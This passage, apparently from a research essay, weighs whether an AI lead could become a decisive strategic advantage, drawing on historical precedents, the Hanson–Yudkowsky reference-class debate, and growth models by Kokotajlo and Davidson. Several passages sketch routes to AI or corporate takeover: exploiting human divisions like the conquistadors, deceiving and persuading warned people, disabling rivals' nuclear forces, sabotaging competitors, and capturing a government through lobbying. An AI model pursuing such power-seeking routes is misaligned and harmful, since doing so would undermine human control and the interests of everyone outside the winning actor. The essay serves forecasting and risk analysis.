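The second country in every row was a superpower spending heavily to catch up. Other countries took longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb seven years after the United States, and China sent its first person into space 42 years after the Soviet Union. The table is therefore better evidence of how quickly a well-matched rival catches up than of how fast technology spreads in general.

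None of these leads gave one superpower control of the other. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), the nuclear historian Robert Norris says the Soviet Union eventually matched every major American advance, including smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. He thinks the belief that technical superiority would bring security was one of the main causes of the arms race. But people did the research on both sides of all these races. If AI does the research, a gap of a few months could contain much more progress than it did in 1957.

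### How like a bomb AI is

Official stockpile figures show that the United States had only 50 atomic bombs three years after Hiroshima. A developer can copy a finished AI system in minutes and run it on every suitable computer it owns. A commenter on Christiano's post thought this difference made the bomb a poor comparison for AI. Slow production was one of the main reasons the American monopoly was weak, and an AI leader would not need years to produce its first thousand copies.

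The copies still need computers, though, and many of their uses also require equipment or people. An AI system might disable a power grid with only an internet connection, but to defeat an army or occupy a country it would need drones or robots, which someone would have to build, or soldiers persuaded to cooperate. Harmon's committee similarly concluded that the bomb could wreck a city but not hold territory. An AI lead would be most like the atomic one if it mainly produced a few powerful weapons, and much more dangerous if the AI could also run factories and armies.

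A shortage of advanced chips could restrain AI as a shortage of uranium restrained the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the two because few places produce the chips and governments can track them. The comparison is imperfect because highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous system. A nuclear test also scatters radioactive dust that a plane can collect, but a successful training run leaves nothing comparable. Rivals might therefore know even less about each other's progress in AI than the United States knew about the Soviet bomb.

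The atomic bomb and AI also differ in who owns them. The American government paid for the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.4 percent of national output according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Private companies built and ran some of the plants, but the government owned the bombs and the president decided whether to drop them. Today some of the world's largest companies finance what Hendrycks and colleagues call "AI Manhattan Projects". These companies have no armies, and they earn money by selling access to their AI systems to customers, including foreign ones, whereas the government never sold atomic bombs.

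A government could take control of the leading AI company, and Bostrom expects large powers to consider doing so if they see an intelligence explosion coming. But the government would first have to notice the company's progress. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret from the public and most of Congress despite its huge workforce, though not from Soviet spies. An AI company needs far fewer employees, but its data centers are large and use enormous amounts of electricity. It is harder for outsiders to see what its AI systems can do. If the company does not tell its government, the country's leaders might not know how large their lead in AI is, and a foreign intelligence service might find out before they do.

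## How to choose a reference class when there are so few cases

Anyone who uses farming, industry, the atomic bomb and the rise of humans to forecast AI has to decide how much each should count. The four differ so much that this choice can determine the forecast. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone can make it well.

### Drawing from the same barrel

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman was writing a high-school textbook on decision making with a group of colleagues in Israel. In an interview quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he recalls asking each of them to write down when they would hand in the finished book, and all the answers fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken roughly seven to ten years. He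 also rated their own group as slightly below average. He had known this when he wrote his own optimistic estimate.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works when past cases are numerous and resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other. He compares such forecasts to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. As an example, he describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who planned in detail where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

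AI might pass the second half of that test only because the four cases vary so much. The bomb took one government a few years, while farming took thousands of years and had no government behind it, so AI may differ from the four cases no more than they differ from one another. But four cases this different tell you little about what to expect from the next one.

Yudkowsky uses "reference class tennis" to describe a dispute in which each side picks its own reference class. A LessWrong user called taw had put the expected AI revolution in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which taw said had never come true. Hanson put it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, where anyone who expected things to go on much as before would have been badly wrong. Whatever happens, one of the three classes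 will look like the obvious choice afterward. People will say the AI transition resembled the origin of life if one AI takes over, or beliefs in a coming new world, such as the prophecies of Daniel, if nothing happens.

He also suspected that people choose a class because it supports what they already believe, then present the result as neutral statistics. In the comments, Hanson said the obvious outside view on meeting aliens was the history of earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why it was not the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology improved, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens.

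Hanson answered that he had never relied on one projection alone. He had kept discussing the subject long after posting it in June 2008, and his replies to Yudkowsky contained much more. He also saw the difference between the two views as one of degree, with outside views relying more on visible features of known value and inside views more on hidden features and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end the conversation, but thought he had done so in one post, *Outside View of Singularity*. Yudkowsky had a point, because the post warned readers to "expect to hear excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception, which casts doubt on objections before anyone has made them.

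Hanson was less confident than this warning suggests. In his debate with Yudkowsky, published in 2013, he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. He also said they seemed to agree that long historical trends are suggestive, but not strongly so.

### Testing ideas near and applying them far

Hanson thought it was wrong to contrast deep causes with superficial analogies, because every comparison ignores some details and whether it is a good one depends on its purpose. A hammer and a mask may have similar textures and colors, which matters for decorating a wall but not for estimating the weight of a tool kit. He argued that farming, industry and the rise of humans are alike in ways that matter under economists' ideas about growth and innovation, and that the same ideas apply to machine minds.

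Yudkowsky replied that somebody still has to work out which features matter. Hanson had said that a hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit. But a thin ten-foot pin has little volume or mass and would still be awkward to pack. You notice that shape matters by imagining packing it, which is reasoning about causes. Yudkowsky thought that using the single word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion.

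Hanson's main defense was that we should test ideas on things close at hand before applying them to distant ones. If an astronomer explained the great voids of space with a new kind of matter, we would want to find or make some of that matter nearby before believing it. New theories are easy to invent, and we have few chances to catch a bad one when its subject is strange and distant. Hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing theories of economic growth, whereas Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization were largely his own and few others had used them.

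This advice is sensible and would protect a forecaster from many false alarms, but it could still miss a real break with the past. Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested only on the world before humans, would have predicted human intelligence. Hanson admitted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to forecast well.

Yudkowsky's other objection was that several theories can fit the same record equally well. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could be a function of time, of rapidly growing investment, or of the work of engineers who think at human speed. These theories predict different things once the engineers are machines that think a million times faster. He complained that even Hanson's own economic model of machine intelligence left out minds faster than human ones. Hanson replied that simple models normally combine the number,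 hours, training and speed of workers into one quantity of labor. That is a fair defense of the model as economics, but hiring a hundred times as many researchers may not achieve as much as giving the original researchers a hundred times as long.

For new situations, Yudkowsky recommended what he called the weak inside view. An engineer can calculate a rocket's path to the Moon before anyone has flown it, and a manager can estimate a software project from earlier projects. Where neither method works, Yudkowsky would think through the causes and draw only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side. For example, he argued that progress should speed up if researchers think a million times faster, but he would not say by how much.

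That conclusion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply a single winner. To show that there would be one, Yudkowsky also had to argue that improvements would stay inside the project that made them, and the arguments about that are much more evenly balanced. By his own standard, the weak inside view supports fast progress better than it supports one AI ruling the world.

### The conquistadors as a rival precedent

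*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) proposes cases that growth curves leave out. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than two hundred men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

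Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with a modest advantage in technology can occasionally conquer a huge region if it is also better at strategy and diplomacy. The conquistadors had learned from earlier conquests, and the people they attacked had no comparable experience. If this is right, Christiano's estimate that a team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world is too high, because a conqueror can use other people's resources.

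Historians disagree about how much so few Spaniards achieved. University of Warwick lecture notes quote Inga Clendinnen's question of how some four hundred adventurers could defeat a great power on its home ground, and mention the smallpox that devastated the Aztec capital. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall calls it a myth that vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down empires. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, he argues that the conquistadors had far more native allies than men of their own, and that the conquest was in many respects a civil war.

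Kokotajlo gave a good answer about the allies in a comment on Grace's 2014 post, where he wrote that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. The precedent is then about the ability to exploit divisions, which matters more for AI than any comparison of guns and swords.

Disease is a harder objection to answer. It played no comparable part in Afonso's success, but he took ports rather than empires. According to Asian Review of Books, J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans made little impression outside the Americas until well into the eighteenth century. The biggest conquests therefore came where disease helped most.

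It is easy to add more successes to the list of conquerors, but a forecaster who wants to know how often small forces win has to count the defeats as well. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds the Normans, who defeated the army of a much larger kingdom at Hastings in 1066 with a few thousand troops. But the English had destroyed a Norwegian invasion less than three weeks earlier. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched about three hundred Spaniards into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico.

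The conquistadors did not keep the power they won. Rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541, and the Spanish crown sent viceroys to govern both Mexico and Peru. If a company gained power through AI, its government might likewise seize that power.

### What happens when you count

Kahneman's advice in *Reference Class Forecasting* is to use several reference classes and to think further if their estimates differ. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried this for superhuman AI, and the classes gave very different estimates. His estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. His estimates of how much of humanity's current resources AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 percent.

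Even within a single reference class, the answer depended heavily on the method of averaging. For the share of resources that a newly intelligent species takes over, his weighted average was 6 percent. A geometric mean of the same figures, which is much more sensitive to very small values, was 0.014 percent, more than 400 times lower.

When he estimated a chance from past inventions, Freitas-Groff started from a probability distribution called Beta(0.5, 0.5). In effect, it adds half a success and half a failure to the record:

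estimated chance = (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Here *n* is the number of past cases and *k* is the number in which the event happened. With no cases, the rule gives 50 percent. It never gives zero, which is useful because an event that has not happened in four cases may still happen in the fifth.

The table applies this rule to the question of whether a transition produces a winner. The first list contains the rise of humans, farming, industry and the bomb. The second adds Cortés and Pizarro. The third also adds electricity, the telephone, the internal combustion engine and the computer, none of which counts as producing a winner.

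| What counts as a winner | Four main cases | With Cortés and Pizarro | With four general technologies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor controls the world | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| One actor conquers societies much larger than itself | 10% | 36% | 23% |
| A group, united or not, displaces or dominates most outsiders | 70% | 79% | 50% |

Nobody in any of the lists controlled the world. Only Cortés and Pizarro count under the second definition, and only if we credit them with what their allies did. Under the third, humans, farmers and the industrial countries count as well, but the United States with the atomic bomb does not.

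The definition affects the estimates here more than the list does. Changing the list moves an estimate by at most 29 percentage points, while switching from the strictest definition to the loosest moves it by at least 45. Someone who argues that one AI will probably rule the world because humans dominate other animals is using evidence for the bottom row to support a claim about the top row.

The small numbers in the top row also carry very little information. The 10 percent comes entirely from the half success that the rule adds. Adding a whole success and a whole failure instead would give 17 percent. A forecaster could also lower the top row to about 1 percent by adding forty more inventions to the third list, without learning anything about AI.

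Freitas-Groff thinks such exercises have some value despite reference class tennis, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his results, the more weight one gives to what humans did to other animals, the more one should worry about AI. This helps people find where they disagree, but it does not settle how much weight that comparison deserves.

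### Comparing causes instead

In the comments on his 2010 post, Yudkowsky suggested stripping the labels from past events and asking what the remaining facts imply about AI. A forecaster can also ask which causes helped or hindered a single winner in each case, and whether those causes are present in AI. This approach also fits Hanson's rule, because forecasters can use ordinary competition between firms to test many of the causes, including some that Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed.

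| Feature | Rise of humans | Farming | Industry | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to copy the leader, in doublings | Other apes never did | More than 1 for some foragers | 1.6 for Belgium, 3.3 for Germany | 6.4 |
| Dependence on others' inputs | Low | Low | High | Some, for uranium and air bases |
| Ease of secrecy | Other apes could not learn it anyway | Very low | Low | Moderate |
| Did the winner act as one? | No | No | No | Yes |
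| Could the gain become force? | Yes, against other animals | Partly, through numbers | Yes, against countries without industry | Yes, but it could not hold territory |

The first row shows the time others took to catch up, divided by the time the new economy took to double. The doubling times for farming and industry, 900 and 15 years, are the ones Hanson gave in IEEE Spectrum. Foragers near Britain and Denmark lived within reach of farmers for about a thousand years without taking up farming. Belgium took 24 years and Germany took 50 to reach Britain's 1830 level of industrial output per person. The bomb did not change economic growth, so its figure is the number of times the American stockpile doubled as it grew from 2 weapons in 1945 to 170 in 1949.

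A leader's advantage can multiply if rivals need many doublings to copy its AI, but it is unclear which doublings to count. World output took about 75 years to double in the mid-nineteenth century, and by that measure Belgium matched Britain's 1830 level in a third of a doubling. A developer's computing power, its research progress and the world economy may double at very different rates. The atomic bomb shows that even six doublings of the leader's arsenal may not be decisive when it starts with two weapons.

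AI looks most like industry in its dependence on others. This dependence makes a single winner less likely as long as the suppliers of chips and electricity can refuse to supply the leader. But they may not want to refuse. Belgium, for example, supplied uranium from the Congo to the United States and not to the Soviet Union. Suppliers who side with the leader make it stronger, and a government might also compel them to supply it.

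Secrecy favors a single winner mainly while a developer keeps its best system for internal use. Success also reveals some secrets, because a public demonstration of a much more capable AI would show rivals that the effort was worth making, as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb.

AI differs most clearly from farming, industry and the rise of humans in that a single owner could direct millions of AI workers, which would make it easier for the winner to act as one. This makes a single winner more likely than those three cases suggest, provided the workers stay united and the company and its government want the same thing.

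The hardest feature to judge is whether a lead in AI could be turned into military force. Wealth alone would not overcome nuclear-armed states, but an AI that could disable their weapons might. The leader might also need little force of its own if it could direct other people's, as the conquistadors did. That would depend on how well an AI could persuade and deceive people who, unlike the Aztecs facing Cortés, had been warned about it.

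No past case had all five features in the leader's favor. Early humans had an advantage that other apes could not copy, and they needed no outside suppliers, but they could not act as a single group. The American government could act as a single group, but it needed foreign bases, and its weapon could not occupy a country. AI might be the first case to combine the advantages, so the absence of a world ruler in the four past cases is only weak evidence against one now. But anyone who predicts a world ruler has to show that the combination is likely, because it has never occurred before.

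Choosing features leaves room for bias too. Hanson's list had fifteen. Even if each of the five here were a yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them, so we can't learn from the historical record how much each feature matters. But while the transition is still under way, people can measure how long rivals take to match a new AI system and find out who makes its chips, whereas they can't measure how much AI resembles the origin of life.

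## Whether faster growth turns a short lead into a decisive one

Leads in AI tend to last months. If AI greatly speeds up research and production, a few months could bring as much progress as several decades of the industrial era, so a short lead could be decisive. Some forecasters conclude that even a gradual takeoff could produce a single winner.

### Thirty years in three

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that faster growth could make a short lead decisive. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's slogan that the AI transition will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

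Kokotajlo began with imaginary wars between countries from different dates. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about the same edge over the entire world of 1910 as a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent. Such a player wins about 90 percent of the time. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition.

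He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was decisive then, a 3-year lead would be decisive when progress is 10 times faster. At 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 years (just under four months) would be enough.

The case that a technological lead of about 30 years would be decisive is weaker than a comparison of ships and planes suggests. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 needed more fuel and other supplies than the world of 1910 could have provided, though Kokotajlo thought it would have conquered western Europe before running short. A lead of that size also wins battles more reliably than it gives lasting control. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, which the United States attacked in 2001 with weapons decades ahead of most of the defenders'. The capital fell within weeks, but the Taliban were back in power 20 years later.

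AI may also speed up some things much more than others. *Against racing to AGI* notes that military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and that robotics has progressed fairly slowly. Suppose AI research runs 100 times faster but weapons factories run only twice as fast. A six-month lead would then equal 50 years of research at the old pace, but only one year of production.

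### Public ideas and hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo used a simple model to show why a project could dominate the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use every public idea and its own hoard, but not the hoards of others.

Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader keeps another 60 secret, and each of twenty rivals keeps another 30 secret. The rivals have up to 600 secret ideas between them, ten times as many as the leader. But each rival can use only 1,030 ideas, while the leader can use 1,060. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader will pull further ahead of each rival.

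The rivals could pool their secrets. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult because AI research depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also noted that a successful coalition would be another project that might win. But a coalition of twenty projects would have to agree on what to do after winning.

Hoarded ideas can also spread through leaks, spying and sales. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because they would still involve humans and human organizations. He thought a company could keep its secrets better than industrial Britain had, and could put off selling its best ideas for years as long as investors or a parent company paid its bills. DeepMind, for example, was then costing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

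Christiano disagreed about funding, arguing that a company that refuses to sell its technology should fall behind one that sells it and spends the income on research. The company's funding problem would get worse in a boom, because investors rich enough to support the leader one year might be relatively poor three years later.

There are at least two ways around Christiano's objection. A company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google profits from its search engine without publishing its methods. Or a government could fund a secret project by taxing the whole economy, so that the project's budget would grow as the economy boomed. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a private laboratory that sells nothing.

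In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, but his own conversion gives only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

### Two cars on a ramp

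Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which none of his critics had noticed. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of discoveries the leader has that a rival lacks, and a clock-time lead is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's present position. When everyone makes discoveries faster, the same idea lead amounts to a shorter clock-time lead.

Suppose a field produces 10 ideas a year. A leader who is 3 years ahead is then hoarding 30 ideas, and one who is 30 years ahead is hoarding 300. If the pace rises to 100 ideas a year, 30 hoarded ideas give a lead of only 0.3 years, and a 3-year lead requires 300. Keeping a 3-year lead while progress becomes ten times faster is therefore almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years would have been at the old pace.

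Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens to two projects that rely entirely on their own ideas. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows a little, while the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

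For example, suppose the pace has risen to 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public. Each year the leader finds 10 more for itself and its rival finds 9. After three years the leader's advantage has grown from 30 ideas to 33, but its lead in time has shrunk from three years to about four months because the pace is now so much faster.

Kokotajlo withdrew his claim that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years had a reasonable chance of lasting through a gradual takeoff. He still thought such a lead would probably be decisive if it lasted, and that such leads are fairly common. He also thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead.

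We can check that last claim with his numbers. In the example, a 30-year lead at the old pace and a 3-year lead at ten times the pace both come to 300 hoarded ideas. The table shows how long a leader with 30 hoarded ideas would take to reach 300 if it kept everything it discovered and its rivals discovered nothing.

| Leader's share of all discoveries | 10 ideas a year | 100 ideas a year | 1,000 ideas a year |
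|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2,700 years | 270 years | 27 years |
| 10 percent | 270 years | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30 percent | 90 years | 9 years | 11 months |

At ten times the old pace, even a company with 30 percent of the research would need nine years to hoard 300 discoveries. At a hundred times, it would need 11 months. In both cases, the whole field would have made 900 more discoveries by then. If a takeoff consists of a fixed number of discoveries, making them faster does not by itself help the leader hoard enough of them to gain a decisive lead.

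Faster growth can still make a lead decisive if secrets leak at a human pace, because rivals then have too little time to copy the company's ideas. Suppose 20 of those ideas leak every year, however fast research is going. At 100 ideas a year, the company finds 30, loses 20 and needs 27 years to reach 300. At 1,000 ideas a year, it finds 300, loses 20 and gets there in less than a year.

Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would help the leader, but he did not know whether this would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of its lead in clock time. He still tentatively expected a decisive advantage to be more likely in the AI transition than in the past.

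Christiano accepted much of this for states. He thought a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same, since a company with more computing power than all its rivals combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism, helped by its technology, rather than fighting it.

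### How one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson's August 2025 article for Forethought considers a lead in production rather than ideas. At present, if two countries' economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work people do. A country could then use its output to make more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He notes that most economists do not expect such a large change.

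He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here *Y0* is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years since the start, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table uses *k* = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, so the larger country grows by 2 percent a year at first and the smaller one by 1 percent.

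| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger economy would become infinite in year 50, so the equation can hold only until some physical limit slows growth. Until then, the smaller country follows exactly the same path 50 years behind. As with the two cars, the lead in time stays the same, but the larger country goes from producing twice as much as the smaller one to producing 51 times as much.

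Davidson gives a more realistic example in a footnote. A country with 50 percent more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If it is still 14 years ahead when economies double every two years, it is seven doublings ahead. It then produces 128 times as much as its rival, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

The equation treats each country as isolated. But Switzerland and Singapore became rich despite being small, because they could use ideas from much larger places and sell goods to them. Two of Davidson's four objections to his own argument concern this kind of exchange.

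### Trade and suppliers

If countries trade freely, the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded together without it, they would start three times as large and grow faster. With *k* = 0.01 and starting outputs of 1 and 3, the American share would fall from 25 percent to under 5 percent in 30 years. Davidson therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

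He thinks a lead in AI could get the United States there if it brought the eightfold gain he credits to Britain. The ratio of American output to everyone else's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, so the United States would produce about 70 percent of world output. China's ratio would go from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two-thirds. But much of Britain's rise came before the factories, so an eightfold gain is a generous assumption.

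A group of allies might not need such a gain. Forethought puts the United States at 25 percent of world output, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. Together they have 50.5 percent, so losing even Australia would put them below half. Their share is also well below half after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, which probably better reflects how much each country can physically produce.

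Davidson's next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and many other specialized suppliers around the world. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what those suppliers know.

He replies that a country with more than half of world output could withstand the loss. If everyone's output fell to a third, the leader would still have more than half and be on course to outgrow the rest. An economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would do so in 11 days. The leader could also separate from its trading partners gradually, or threaten to leave to get a favorable deal.

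This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. Suppose the United States has 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world 40. If American output fell to a third of its previous level and the others' output fell to half, each side would produce 20 percent of the original world total, and the United States would lose its majority. A country that leads in AI but imports its chips could easily lose more than the others.

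### Copying and splitting

The objection that worries Davidson most is diffusion, in which others copy discoveries that the leader had to make from scratch. China and Japan once grew much faster than the United States partly by adopting technology that already existed. AI developers reveal useful clues even when they publish little. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar models much easier to build, because a graph in it showed that the model did better when it had more computing power to work out its answers. Buyers can also take apart robots and chips to learn how they work.

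If the United States led, each American company would gain from selling its technology abroad, but each sale would also help the buyer's country learn to make the technology. The seller has no reason to take that into account, so the government would have to block profitable sales to stop the technology from spreading.

Davidson also expects much of the new production to take place outside the leading country. Even if the United States had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. For example, American AI might show German workers how to build robots with German machines. Those robots would build more robots in Germany, and the German government could tax what they produced. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, German firms might keep most of the profit.

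He thinks a leader could overcome diffusion only with a large and well-coordinated effort. A small group that seized power in the United States might mount such an effort, using obedient AI to run the government and block trade. More likely, a group of democracies would do so by extending the current restrictions on selling AI chips to authoritarian countries.

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, wants governments to make the kind of effort Davidson describes. It says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talented researchers, loopholes in chip controls, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States has closed the loopholes and disrupted the distillation. The company has an obvious commercial interest in limiting Chinese competition.

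His last objection is that outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the winners could do the same to the other 25. After seven rounds, only two people would be left in the winning bloc. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson lists several reasons why people might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make promises that nobody could break. He finds it more convincing that members of a bloc might share an ideology that no smaller group could replace, or that the bloc might be one country, whose government could stop part of the population from breaking away. A reader questioned the last point because governments get much of their power from their populations. If AI did most of the work and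 a few people owned it, the government might be unable to stop those owners from leaving.

### Whether leaks would dry up

In a reply to the Forethought article, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson expected too much copying. People would still leak secrets and take products apart at human speed, so if the leader progressed 100 times faster than normal, a copied design would be obsolete before anyone could build it. He also thought the leader's secrets would be safer because AIs would do the research. No human would need to know the important details, and a foreign spy could not get a job as a researcher.

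Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as design, since someone copying starts with more clues. He agreed that there would be less spying, but thought developers gave away more information by selling and publishing than they lost to spies.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo had in mind one country with superintelligent AI and others with none. Davidson pictured a rival about six months behind, with capable AI of its own, and third countries buying AI from both.

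Even a six-month lead could be large in a fast takeoff. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's view that months could separate roughly human-level AI from "substantially superhuman AI systems". Davidson made a similar estimate for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write. When progress in the scenario is fastest, a six-month lead would be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much more skilled and thinking four times faster. Davidson conceded that a country using the weaker AI might then be too slow to copy the leader.

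But he expected the rapid improvement in software to end eventually, after which the rival would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. The outcome would then depend on how much the leader had built in the meantime. A six-month lead would let it expand its factories and robots by about 40 percent if they doubled every year, or 64-fold if they doubled every month.

Existing suppliers might slow the leader further. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and work with the rival instead. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI would find a way around the company, perhaps by stealing its data or paying its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson doubted that theft would be enough, because much of ASML's knowledge is in its employees' heads or on machines not connected to the internet. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader could sabotage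 its rivals and so keep its monopoly for years.

Kokotajlo suggested that Israel could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He then realized that the United States, with more than ten times as much computing power, would probably catch up quickly, so he had to assume that the United States would still need six months to do so. Other small leaders face the same problem, because a rival with far more computing power can catch up faster than its starting position suggests.

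His argument that leaks would stop is convincing if the leader keeps its best AI to itself, but much less so if it sells that AI abroad, where customers could use it to copy the leader's other products. A country might therefore have to choose between getting rich quickly and staying far ahead.

### Making a lead permanent

Even a country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead. Once it had little left to discover, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Davidson thinks it could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else.

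He does not know whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take 90 percent of the solar system or would get only 60 percent. But even if countries divided space in proportion to their output, the division could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90 percent of world output at the time would keep 90 percent of the resources after losing its technological lead. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it would matter only if someone could enforce it.

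Davidson deliberately left war out of his argument, and later agreed that he should have discussed nuclear deterrence. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either. Davidson answered that a country with most of the world's output would eventually develop the technology to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons. If so, its economic lead would become decisive only once it had that technology.

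### One company against the world

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it surprisingly plausible. A company can coordinate its decisions better than a country and can more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips.

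The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning its factories, machines, buildings and other equipment. Davidson estimates the total at $400 trillion, four times world output. If the company started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

The calculation is very sensitive to the doubling time. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about one year for the period just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. His example also assumes that the rest of the world's capital stays unchanged. If that capital doubled to $800 trillion in the same nine months, the company's $512 trillion would still be less than the rest of the world's total.

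Davidson later became somewhat less skeptical. He decided that the important period comes after AI software has improved enormously, when the company could design much better robots. In the most plausible case he could find, the company had a lead of about six months and a starting investment of about $250 billion. To reach $400 trillion in six months, that capital would have to double about every 17 days. Davidson expected growth to speed up along the way, but he still thought the company would probably fail.

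The government would also have strong reasons to stop a company gaining this much industrial power. Davidson expects the company to lobby, fight in court and try to make the government dependent on its services.

### Leads that feed themselves

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, used a formal model to ask when a short lead fades and when it grows. The model has a leading and a following bloc. The leader has a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in technology, in the use of AI and in hardware. Once the head start has faded, the technology gap changes according to this equation:

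dx/dt = λ·x + β·z

Here *x* is the technology gap on a logarithmic scale, *z* is the gap in how widely the two blocs use AI, and β measures how much developers learn from that use. If λ is negative, rivals tend to catch up. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further.

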